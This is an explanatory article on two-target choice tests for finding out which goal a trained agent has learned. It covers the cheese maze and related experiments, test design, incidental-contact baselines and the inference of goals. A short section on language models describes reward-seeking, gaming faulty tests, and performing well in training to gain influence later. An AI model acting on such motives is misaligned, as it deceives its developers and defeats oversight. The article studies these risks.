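# Two-target choice tests for learned goals: offering an agent the intended goal and its proxy at once

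## Why training can leave two goals indistinguishable

A two-target choice test shows which of two goals a trained AI agent pursues. The experimenter offers the agent both the thing its designer wanted it to pursue and something that happened to accompany that thing throughout training, then records which one the agent takes. Researchers need such tests because an agent's behaviour in training often fits both goals equally well. The standard example is a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lies in or near the top-right corner. After enough training, the mouse reaches both the cheese and the corner quickly and reliably, so researchers cannot tell from its training record which of the two it was heading for.

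### The cheese maze

The mouse is a reinforcement-learning agent. Such agents are usually neural networks. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward from its environment. A training algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions followed by high reward more likely. The agent acts in episodes, each of which starts with it on some square and ends when it reaches the goal or time runs out.

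In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) train agents in mazes. The agent sees a picture of an 8-by-8 maze and can move up, down, left or right. It earns +1 for the move that reaches the goal object and loses 0.1 for each move before that, and the episode ends after at most 200 steps. An agent that needs six moves ends with 0.5, and one that needs sixteen ends with −0.5, so training favours short routes. The mazes are procedurally generated, meaning a program draws a new one for every episode, so the agent has to learn to navigate instead of memorizing a single route.

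The cheese version comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They modified a maze game from Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated video games for training agents. The original game places the cheese at random, and their only change was to put it in the upper right corner of every training maze. The walls still varied from episode to episode. When they later placed the cheese at random again, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a related agent whose training cheese could lie anywhere in the top-right 5-by-5 block of squares. This agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

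Here, reaching the cheese is the *intended goal*, which the designer rewarded and wants the agent to pursue. Reaching the corner is a *proxy*, something that coincided with the intended goal in training. The two can lead to different places *out of distribution*, meaning in situations of a kind the agent did not meet in training, such as a maze with the cheese at the bottom left.

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, a mouse that always heads for the cheese behaves the same way as one that always heads for the corner. Both take the same shortest path and collect the same reward at the same step. The training algorithm uses only moves and rewards, so it cannot distinguish between the two mice.

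Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this situation *goal-environment ambiguity*. A training environment has this ambiguity between two reward functions U and U′ if, in every situation that training includes, U and U′ have exactly the same optimal policies, where a policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. Their Lemma 1 applies to any training procedure that may output any agent that is optimal in training. Under this ambiguity, if U′ leads to very bad results by the standard of U somewhere outside training, the procedure may output an agent that optimizes U′ there. This is because an agent that pursues U′ everywhere is also optimal for U throughout training, so the procedure cannot reject it.

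The lemma assumes that training treats all agents that score well alike, but real training algorithms favour some over others. Langosco and colleagues expect them to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxy depends on simpler features of the observation or because it gives more frequent feedback. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that a network's random starting weights can also decide which of two equally good solutions training finds. The lemma shows only that an agent may learn the wrong goal, so it takes an experiment to find out which goal a particular agent has learned.

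### Losing the ability and keeping it

An agent can fail in a new setting for different reasons. Shah and colleagues show two kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent moves through a 3D landscape full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the outset. In training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost the ability to act coherently and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead swapped the partner for a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly and collected penalty after penalty, even though its observations included those penalties. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

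Following the wrong bot is a case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues, who took the term from Shah and colleagues, consider it potentially more dangerous than plain incompetence, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent only has accidents.

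Langosco and colleagues also tried to make "competent" measurable. For an agent's path through a small grid, they computed the probability of that path if the agent was pursuing a goal square, averaged over all possible goal squares, and its probability if the agent was following an arbitrary rule for moving, with no goal. For a policy that walked to the place where the goal used to be, the negative logarithms of these probabilities were 14.1 and 30 (lower means more probable), so the policy was almost certainly goal-directed. For a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting square changed, they were 72 and 69, and the probability that it was goal-directed was only about 7%. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so outside small grids researchers still need to watch where the agent goes.

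Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Under this definition, a mouse that walks to the corner because it can no longer find its way to cheese anywhere else has a capability problem.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes "goal misspecification", where the goal a developer or user gives a model is an imperfect stand-in for what they want, from "goal misgeneralisation", where the model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. Its example of misgeneralisation is an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The reward was correct there, as it was in the cheese maze, where the designers rewarded the mouse only for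 cheese.

### One target or two

To find out what an agent has learned, an experimenter can offer it the candidate goals separately or together. In a *single-target test*, the experimenter offers only one of the two targets and records whether the agent reaches it. For example, if an agent has learned to go to a red cross in the mazes of Brown and Young, the experimenter can put it in a maze that contains only a blue cross and count how often it reaches that cross within the 200-step limit. A high count means that the agent will go to a cross of another colour when there is no other target.

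In a *two-target test* the agent can reach either of two separated targets in the same episode, so its behaviour reveals a choice. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, for example, the agent can follow the shape or the colour of its old goal, but it cannot reach both objects first. Brown and Young trained their agents with a single goal object and then tested them on pairs. For each pair they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither. The agent might well go to either object when that object is alone in the maze, in which case only the paired episodes would show a preference.

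The corner is always present in the cheese maze, so removing the cheese gives a single-target test for the corner, and moving the cheese elsewhere usually gives a two-target test. It doesn't always, because a mouse heading for the corner will also pick up any cheese on its way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the cheese maze with the top-left corner as the proxy, and for this reason counts mazes with the cheese away from the corner as separating the two goals only "in most cases". By its criterion, a maze fails to separate the goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. The converse isn't required, because what matters for training is whether pursuing the proxy ever reduces the agent's reward.

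### The 2019 proposals

The idea of training an agent on goals that coincide and testing it where they differ predates the experiments. Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) included it among several projects for others to take up. (Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the objective that its training rewarded.) Under the heading "Objective unidentifiability", Hubinger proposed training an agent in an environment where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it in environments that distinguish between them. The aim was to learn which proxies models tend to pick up, and whether a different architecture or a larger model would change this.

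A follow-up post of 23 September 2019 turned this into a maze task. An agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. It then faces a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. It may fail to navigate at all, go to the end, or navigate competently to the arrow. Hubinger wanted a demonstration of the last outcome. Langosco and colleagues credit Hubinger with the idea behind their cheese maze, but in their version the visible object is the intended goal and the place is the proxy. In both mazes, which of the two is the right goal depends on what the designer wanted, not on anything in the maze itself.

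In the same month Matthew Barnett proposed a maze with keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. In training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so an agent that simply collects keys will keep running into chests and do well. The experimenter then reverses the proportions. An agent that has learned to value keys for their own sake should keep gathering them even when it doesn't need any more. The agent that Langosco and colleagues later trained did go out of its way to collect keys. Barnett compared this with the human appetite for calories, which served people well when food was scarce. The key is a proxy that is also a means to the intended goal, unlike the corner, which is only where the cheese happened to be.

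Hubinger also saw an objection to this approach. If an experimenter deliberately makes two reward functions identical in training, it is hardly surprising that the agent follows the unintended one. The demonstration might be too trivial to reveal much about training environments where nobody made the rewards match on purpose.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues partly answer this, because the two goals did not always coincide in their training. Suppose that a fraction α of the training mazes separates the cheese from the corner, and that the total reward in any maze lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses nothing in the other mazes and at most 1 in each separating maze, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best score, and α is no larger than ε, it can still produce the corner-seeking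 mouse.

They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained on all or none of the separating mazes for comparison. Under ordinary training, which draws mazes from a fixed mixture, the mouse kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner. A variant in which the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese needed only about 1%. In the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough for a great improvement. There is evidently no general threshold, but an agent can train on a fair number of mazes where the corner is the wrong answer and still learn to seek the corner, so the original result looks less like an artefact of perfect overlap. The figures also suggest that designers who know the proxy can reduce misgeneralization by using mazes that separate the goals for training as well as testing. Training methods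 that seek out the mazes where the agent falls furthest short worked in the cheese maze with only 1% of separating mazes in the underlying mixture.

### From mazes to language models

The network that Mini and colleagues examined in the early maze work has 3.5 million parameters, very few by the standards of current AI systems, and can only solve mazes. Since 2025, researchers have been asking the same question about language models, whose candidate goals are harder to identify than a corner of a maze.

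*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) considers a model that learns to write code and receives reward for passing test cases and for a good score from a second model that rates its work. Several motivations would produce the highest-scoring behaviour. The model might want the reward itself, it might have an unrelated long-term goal and perform well in training to gain influence afterwards, or it might have a patchwork of habits, each of which earns reward in some part of the training. These motivations can look alike in training and lead to very different behaviour later. Unlike the mouse, which earned full reward by going to the cheese, a coding model that does only what its developers intended can score below one that also satisfies faulty test cases, so training can actively favour the proxy.

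The ambiguity remains even when the scoring is flawless. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model may learn to report whether the code works or to predict what the engineer would say, and these goals give different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to catch. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) start from the agent that ran past its coin and test the corresponding pair of goals in language models, by setting what a model believes its grader rewards against what it believes its users or developers want.

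## How a two-target test is built

A two-target test starts with a guess about what the agent may have learned instead of the intended goal. The experimenter then needs an episode in which the agent can reach either target, a rule for when the episode ends, and a rule for deciding from the agent's path which target it chose. Small decisions about this design can change the result.

### Choosing the pair

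In the moved-cheese test, the agent chooses between an object and a place, and the experimenter can't remove the place. In the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, the choice is between an object and a direction. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the right-hand end during training. When the experimenters moved the coin to a random accessible spot, the agent generally kept going right.

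If the goal object appears in a new place every episode, its position can't become a proxy, but its appearance still can. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random spot in a maze. They then gave it mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, which set the old goal's colour against its shape. The mouse occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding times when it had to pass through the red line to get there. With so few episodes, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 83% to 95%. Choosing the gem is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the mouse to collect lines, but intended behaviour if the designer wanted it to collect yellow things. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the result in simpler mazes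 and traced much of it to the colour channel through which the network happens to detect its goal.

A test can also pair a goal with a means to it, as in the maze with keys and chests. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although only half of them could be used. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right of the screen.

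Shah and colleagues used apples and shields as a similar pair of targets. Their 14-by-14 grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple earns +1 and a collision with a monster earns -1, but if the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. Shields earn no reward themselves. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

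One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present, and was tested on episodes of 200 steps. After the first 25 steps, trained agents have often destroyed every monster, so further shields are useless, but this agent kept collecting them. It gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, while an agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the 200-step one. The short-episode agent still ate apples, so its goal lay between "shields always" and "shields only when there are monsters".

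An agent with the intended goal also picks up keys and shields, so a single pick-up is weak evidence of which goal it has. These tests only work once the agent has more keys or shields than it can use. The experimenter can arrange this in advance, as in the maze with too many keys, or let the agent bring it about, as when it eliminates all the monsters. The evidence is then how many objects the agent collects, or in what order, which is harder to interpret than a turn towards one of two objects.

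### Separating the targets

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each maze a *level*, and a maze that does not separate the two goals by their criterion a *non-distinguishing* level. They also set a threshold C for how much intended reward an agent can lose by pursuing the proxy. Let V(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns in a given level under the intended goal, and V′(π) the same for the proxy. The level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that maximizes V′ falls short of the best possible V by more than C. With C = 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing.

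Levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing. A level is distinguishing if the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can get to the corner without touching the cheese, because a policy that is perfect at reaching the corner can then stay there until time runs out and get none of the reward for the cheese.

The definition counts a level as distinguishing even when the cheese blocks the only way to the corner. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, so no policy can get to the corner, and all policies tie for best at the proxy with a score of zero. One of them avoids the cheese and so loses reward, which makes the level distinguishing. But the level is useless as a choice test, because a mouse heading for the corner and a mouse heading for the cheese take the same path and stop at the same square. One policy that loses reward is enough for a study of training, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues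 accordingly speak of "possibly" distinguishing levels. In a choice test, the particular mice that the experimenter wants to tell apart must behave differently.

Mini and colleagues ensure this with the *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split. Their mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The mouse's paths to the two targets may start out the same, but once they split they never meet again. If the cheese lies on the path to the corner, there is no decision square and the mouse has no choice to make.

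To get usable mazes, they drew 10,000 at random and ran the mouse once in each. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those where the cheese was in the top-right 5-by-5 block, where it had been in training. Cheese in that block would not have tested behaviour in a new situation and would probably have been only a few steps from the decision square. They kept 5,239 runs, so an experimenter who generates mazes at random should expect to discard many.

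### Making both targets reachable

A maze without loops has a clear decision square, but one object can block the only path to another. In the gem-and-line test, Langosco and colleagues excluded episodes in which the mouse had to cross the line to reach the gem. By their description, they did not exclude episodes in which the gem lay on the path to the line. In those episodes, a mouse heading for the line would have reached the gem first, which may have added to the gem's share. This can hardly explain a rate as high as 89%, but it makes the figure slightly less reliable.

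Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the mazes instead. They fixed the size at 5 by 5 and revised the program that draws the mazes so that it leaves no dead ends. The mouse can then always reach either object without going over the other, so the experimenter no longer has to discard episodes afterwards. But a maze without dead ends contains loops, so there may be several good routes to each object and no single square where the paths part. It therefore makes more sense to score these mazes by which object the mouse touches.

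Abdel Sadek and colleagues generate their mazes by turning each square of a 13-by-13 grid into a wall with 25% probability. They do not check that a path to the cheese exists, so some test mazes are unsolvable. This lowers every agent's average reward alike, and the researchers use agents trained only with randomly placed cheese to show the highest score that can be expected. The flaw would do more harm in a choice test, because an episode in which the mouse can reach only one target is a single-target test.

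### Ending the episode

In the cheese maze, reaching the cheese ends the episode, but reaching the corner does not, so a mouse can run to the corner, wander off and find the cheese before time runs out. If the experimenter records only whether the mouse got the cheese, that run counts as a choice of cheese.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided the problem by ending the episode when the mouse touches either object and giving a different reward for each. The reward shows which object the mouse touched first, so nobody has to watch the path. They needed automatic scoring because they trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes.

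Other studies chose different rules, depending on the pair:

| Test | Study | What ends the episode | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese or corner | Mini and colleagues | The cheese | Whether the mouse reached the cheese |
| Cheese or corner | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | The cheese, or 128 steps | Reward for each goal separately |
| Cheese or dish | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Either object, or 128 steps | Reward for each goal separately |
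| Two coloured shapes | Brown and Young | Either object, or 200 steps | First object reached, or neither |
| Keys and chests | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | The last chest the agent can open, or 128 steps | Reward from chests, and keys carried |
| Apples and shields | Shah and colleagues | 200 steps | Apples and shields over time |

The rule also determines what the agent gives up. A mouse that detours to the corner loses only time, because the cheese is still there afterwards, but a mouse that steps on the dish loses the cheese. The test with the dish therefore shows which object the mouse takes when it can have only one, while a visit to the corner may show only which target it prefers to visit first.

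### Counting a choice

The earliest sign of a choice is the first move away from the decision square. In a follow-up analysis using hand-edited mazes, Peli and Alex, two of the researchers on the cheese-maze network, measured the probability that the network assigns to a first step towards the cheese, instead of how often the mouse got there. The network samples each move from a probability distribution, so a longer path gives the mouse more chances to take a wrong step. If a mouse took the right step 98% of the time and never recovered from a wrong one, it would complete a 5-step path about 90% of the time and a 30-step path only about 55% of the time, even if its preference for the target were the same in both. The mouse in the maze can turn back, so the true effect is smaller, but counting arrivals still makes the preference for distant targets look weaker than it is.

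The first move is an imperfect measure because the mouse may change course later. First contact avoids this problem because it is recorded only when the mouse reaches something. It suits pairs of objects, since touching an object is a definite event that a program can log. For a place or a direction, the experimenter may have to look at where the agent ends up. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues counted an episode as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level.

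In some episodes, the agent reaches neither target. Mini and colleagues found mazes where their mouse went neither to the cheese nor to the corner. Brown and Young count such episodes separately. Without that count, an agent that reaches neither target in 90 of 100 episodes and takes the blue cross in the other ten would appear to have a perfect preference for blue crosses.

Counting failures doesn't identify every incapable agent, however. In the small mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. If the objects are placed randomly, it will reach each about half the time, just like a skilled agent with no preference. But a random agent took 96 steps on average and a trained one took 4, so the researchers plotted each agent's mean episode length next to its choice rate over the same 1,000 test mazes. They note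 that the mean can mislead, since an agent that is quick in most mazes and stuck in the rest may have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4, though they rarely saw this.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues score each agent twice to separate preference from ability. Low reward in distinguishing levels could mean that the mouse wants the corner or that it is lost, so they also computed its *proxy return*, the reward it would have earned if the proxy had been the goal. When the proxy is the corner, this reward is +1 the first time the mouse steps into it. When the proxy is the dish, it is +1 for collecting it. The researchers used proxy rewards only for measurement, not for training. Across their training set-ups, proxy return was high where true return was low, as expected of a mouse that can still navigate but goes to the wrong place. The mice also did well in non-distinguishing levels, which confirmed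 that they had learned the basic task.

For keys and chests, they found it hard to write down a proxy reward because picking up two keys on one trip is sometimes the fastest way to open two chests. They instead recorded the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. Their test levels contain ten keys and three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys has probably overvalued them.

### Touching a target by accident

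Even a capable agent that wants only one target will sometimes touch the other because it lies on the way. Because of this *incidental contact*, an agent can touch an object at a rate above zero without having any interest in it. To interpret a choice rate, the experimenter has to know how often contact would happen by accident.

One way to test whether an agent ignores an object is to make the object invisible. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent in the coin game would capture a coin it couldn't see, and used this as the baseline for an agent that ignores the coin. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level took the coin more often than this baseline, so the coin must still have had some influence on its path.

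Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and got a different result. Their agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes stayed nearly the same when they made the coin invisible, so they concluded that it collected coins only by happening to run into them. The two findings are compatible, because the agents were different and "nearly the same" does not rule out a weak influence. Still, they suggest that experimenters should measure the baseline for each new agent instead of taking it from an earlier study.

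Ramanauskas and Şimşek applied the method to a pair of objects by putting an agent that sought a yellow line into mazes containing the line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. An agent that seeks only the line can therefore be expected to reach it first about 80% of the time, and they treat this figure as full preference. The 20% figure is specific to their 5-by-5 mazes, where each object is usually near the path to the other. In a larger maze with more routes, the agent should step on the invisible object by accident less often.

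Some agents that had learned to seek a red line chose it over a blue or green line more than 80% of the time, which is more often than they would if they were indifferent to the other line. The researchers interpret this as avoidance and suggest that the agents may perceive blue and green lines as walls. This indifference baseline can also be used to correct a measured rate when grading preferences.

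In the test with apples and shields, the baseline was an agent that moves at random. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on longer episodes picked up shields at about the random agent's rate, as expected if they no longer sought them. The agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting more shields than the random agent.

### A fair test maze

The layout below applies these rules to a mouse trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner. The maze is a 9-by-9 grid, with # for walls and dots for open floor. S marks the mouse's starting square, C the cheese, K the corner and D the decision square.

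```
C # # # # # # # K
. # # # # # # # .
. # # # # # # # .
. # # # # # # # .
. . . . D . . . .
# # # # . # # # #
# # # # . # # # #
# # # # . # # # #
# # # # S # # # #
```

The mouse walks four steps up to D and has to turn. Each target is 8 legal steps from D (its *path distance*) and about 5.7 squares from D if walls are ignored (its *straight-line distance*). Both distances can affect a mouse's choice, so if the targets differed in either, a preference for one would be hard to interpret. Neither target lies on the way to the other, and the mouse can reach each in 12 steps, far below a limit of 200.

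The episode ends when the mouse touches C or K. The experimenter records the first move from D, the target that the mouse touches, and any episode that runs out of time. If the mouse often moves toward one target first but touches the other, it is changing its mind or stumbling, and a single choice rate would not show this.

Training mazes usually have many more corridors than this one, so the bare shape might confuse the mouse. The experimenter can add short dead ends, as long as they come in mirror-image pairs so that neither arm offers more chances to get lost.

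Three control runs use the same walls:

- With the cheese at K, both goals lead to the right, and a mouse that still gets lost can't handle the layout.
- With no cheese at all, visits to the empty square at C show how often the mouse goes there by accident.
- With a wall across the right arm and the cheese at C, the mouse can reach only the cheese. If it fails to do so, its choice of the corner in the main test may reflect a lack of ability.

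A mouse might also have a habit of turning right, which in this maze would look like a preference for the corner. The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, or swapping the positions of the two options so that a fixed bias cancels out. The experimenter can't swap the corner with the cheese, but can reflect the whole maze across the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The corner stays where it is, the start moves to the middle of the left edge, and the cheese moves to the bottom right. The mouse now arrives at D heading right and has to turn left for the corner and right for the cheese. A mouse that goes to the corner in both versions isn't simply turning right.

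The agent might still be favouring steps up and to the right, since the route to the corner begins with such a step in both versions. To rule this out, the experimenter can draw a third maze in which the route to the corner begins with a step to the left and the route to the cheese begins with a step to the right, lengthening the corridors until the two routes are equally long again.

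## What a choice shows and what it leaves hidden

When a mouse turns towards the corner and away from the cheese, the experimenter learns which target it preferred on that occasion. To infer the mouse's goals from this, the experimenter has to compare how likely the turn was under each candidate goal and consider what else could have caused it.

### Two agents that only a choice can tell apart

Suppose that training has produced two mice. Agent P values the cheese above the corner and agent Q values the corner above the cheese, but each will go to the target it values less if the other is unavailable. The experimenter puts both through the T-shaped test maze described earlier, with the corner at the end of the right arm, and its three control versions:

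| Maze | Agent P goes to | Agent Q goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | The corner | The corner |
| No cheese | The corner | The corner |
| Cheese on the left, corner walled off | The cheese | The cheese |
| Cheese on the left, corner open | Usually the cheese | Usually the corner |

The maze with the cheese in the corner is like those in training. The maze with no cheese and the maze with the corner walled off are single-target tests, which show that each mouse is able and willing to reach each target. They cannot distinguish P from Q, because the two mice differ only in how they rank the targets, and the ranking affects behaviour only when both targets are available.

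Trained agents don't choose the same way every time. Suppose P ends at the corner in 5% of two-target episodes and Q in 75%, and both end at the cheese otherwise. The experimenter doesn't know which mouse is in the maze and sees one episode end at the corner. That ending is 0.75 / 0.05 = 15 times as probable for Q as for P, so it multiplies the odds on Q by 15. If the experimenter started with even odds, the probability of Q rises from 50% to 15/16, or about 94%. If the experimenter started out 99% sure of P, the probability of Q rises only from 1% to about 13%.

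An ending at the cheese is weaker evidence. It favours P by only 0.95 / 0.25 = 3.8 to 1, because Q takes the cheese fairly often while P hardly ever goes to the corner. If seven of ten episodes end at the corner and three at the cheese, the odds on Q grow by a factor of 15⁷ / 3.8³, or about 3 million. Multiplying this way assumes that the episodes are independent given which mouse is running. Ten runs of the same maze aren't, since a confusing dead end near the cheese would affect all ten.

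Suppose P reaches the corner in 97% of mazes without cheese and Q in 98%. A hundred arrivals in a row would then favour Q by less than 3 to 1, which is much weaker evidence than a single run that ends at the corner when both targets are available.

### Goals missing from the list

The same calculation works for any number of candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues call the reward function that an agent appears to optimize its *behavioural objective*. The experimenter gives each candidate reward function R a prior probability η(R) and works out p(τ | R), the probability that an agent pursuing R would take the path τ. After observing the path, the probability of each candidate is

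η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. A popular choice for p(τ | R) makes it proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that paths with a higher total reward are exponentially more likely. If every candidate makes the observed path equally likely, the probabilities stay where they were. This is what happens with the cheese and the corner in a training maze where they coincide.

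The formula compares only the candidates on the experimenter's list. Suppose a mouse goes to the corner in 40 of 100 two-target episodes. P would have gone there about 5 times and Q about 75 times, so neither fits well, but Q fits the record more than a trillion times better than P. An experimenter who had thought only of P and Q would be certain of Q, even though an agent that goes to the corner 40% of the time fits about 800 billion times better than Q. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and part of the difficulty is knowing which objectives to include.

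In the coin game, the coin had always lain next to the end wall during training, so an agent that ran past the moved coin could have been heading right or heading for the wall. To tell these apart, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. Their agent passed through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

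The agent's training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides the actor's training. The critic had a different proxy from the actor. In a typical episode, its estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. A choice test of this agent would reveal only the actor's proxy, because the critic doesn't choose the moves.

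### Choosing mazes that identify the goal

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, who infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, face the same ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the part of this ambiguity that better experiments can remove from the part they can't.

An agent's behaviour in one maze may be optimal under two reward functions that favour different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh call this *experimental unidentifiability*, and an experimenter can reduce it by testing the agent in more mazes. Langosco and colleagues connect it to goal misgeneralization, which can arise when the situations that distinguish an agent's objective from the intended one appear only at test time.

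*Representational unidentifiability* remains after any number of experiments, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states give an agent the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this as a harmless difference in units. A reward that is the same in every state is a more awkward case, because it makes all behaviour optimal. An agent with no preferences could therefore happen to behave exactly like a cheese-seeker in every maze the experimenter tries.

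Amin and Singh illustrate experimental unidentifiability with an agent that seems to have only one target. From any starting square in a small grid maze, it takes a shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, carries a smaller reward, which the agent collects whenever a shortest path to x runs through y. The agent's behavior in the original maze fits both explanations. By rearranging the walls, the experimenter can discover that y is rewarding too, and that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

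That switch also gives a lower limit on the value of y. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8, as in Amin and Singh's simulations, and the agent stays at the square it reaches. Then going 4 steps to y is at least as good as going 11 steps to x only if the reward at y is at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x. In the original maze the agent always ended at x, so an observer could easily have concluded that y was worth nothing.

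If experimenters could rearrange an agent's world at will, choices between pairs would be enough to recover the whole reward function, apart from its units. Amin and Singh's procedure has three steps:

1. Pair up the states. In each state of a pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and another moves it to the partner state. An agent that stays reveals that its present state is worth at least as much as the partner, however heavily it discounts the future.
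2. Keep the preferred state from each pair and repeat. Each round halves the number of candidates, so 64 states need six rounds to find the best one. The same method finds the worst.
3. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying put and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The probability at which the agent switches gives the value of its state on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

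The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will accept. The choices between pairs are two-target tests without walls or distances that could distort the result, and the gambles also measure how much more the agent values one state than another.

The procedure assumes an agent that always acts optimally. A trained network makes mistakes, and may not be able to act sensibly in a world where one action carries it straight to a distant square. Amin and Singh consider full control over an agent's environment unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who can only build walls. In simulated 10-by-10 grids, they gave one square a reward of 10 and five squares a reward of 1. Even the best of their methods for inferring rewards from a single maze misjudged some square by more than 5. They propose choosing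 each new maze so that, whatever the agent does there, its behaviour will rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. For a choice test, this means using mazes in which the remaining goals would lead the agent to different places.

### Interpreting a rejected target or an even split

A choice rate measures only relative preference. A mouse that goes to the corner in 90% of two-target episodes prefers the corner to the cheese in those mazes, but it may want both strongly, hardly care about either, or even dislike both. An experimenter can check for dislike by letting the mouse avoid both targets until time runs out, since a capable mouse that regularly does so probably wants neither.

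A mouse may also pass over the cheese for reasons other than its ranking. It might not see the cheese, or might be unable to get to it. Single-target controls help with some of these doubts:

| Doubt | Control | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mouse want the cheese at all? | Cheese alone, corner walled off | If it goes there much more often than to the same square when empty, it can see and reach the cheese and wants it to some degree |
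| Can it reach the square where the cheese was? | An object it is known to want, placed on that square | If it arrives promptly, the route is not the problem |
| Is it heading for the corner or just avoiding the cheese? | No cheese | If it still goes straight to the corner, avoidance can't be the whole explanation |
| Does an even split come from a lack of any goal? | Each target alone | If it reaches both promptly, it can pursue either |

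A success with the cheese alone settles several doubts at once, but a failure is much less informative. If the mouse ignores the cheese but readily fetches another object from the same square, it might not see the cheese or might not want it. Single-target episodes can't distinguish these explanations, because in both cases the mouse acts as if the square were empty. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to either make the cheese easier to see or examine the network itself. With a language model, the corresponding doubt is whether it took in what the experimenter told it about the options.

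Walling off the corner makes the maze unlike those in training, where the mouse could always reach the corner. If the mouse runs up against the new wall and stays there, it may be neglecting the cheese because it is trying to reach the corner. The experimenter should therefore look at the mouse's path as well as its final score.

An even split between the targets is particularly hard to interpret. The mouse may value both equally, or it may be wandering without a goal. A mouse that always turns right will also choose each target half the time if the experimenter has counterbalanced the positions. The controls in the table identify a mouse that is wandering, and the separate results for each position reveal one that always turns right.

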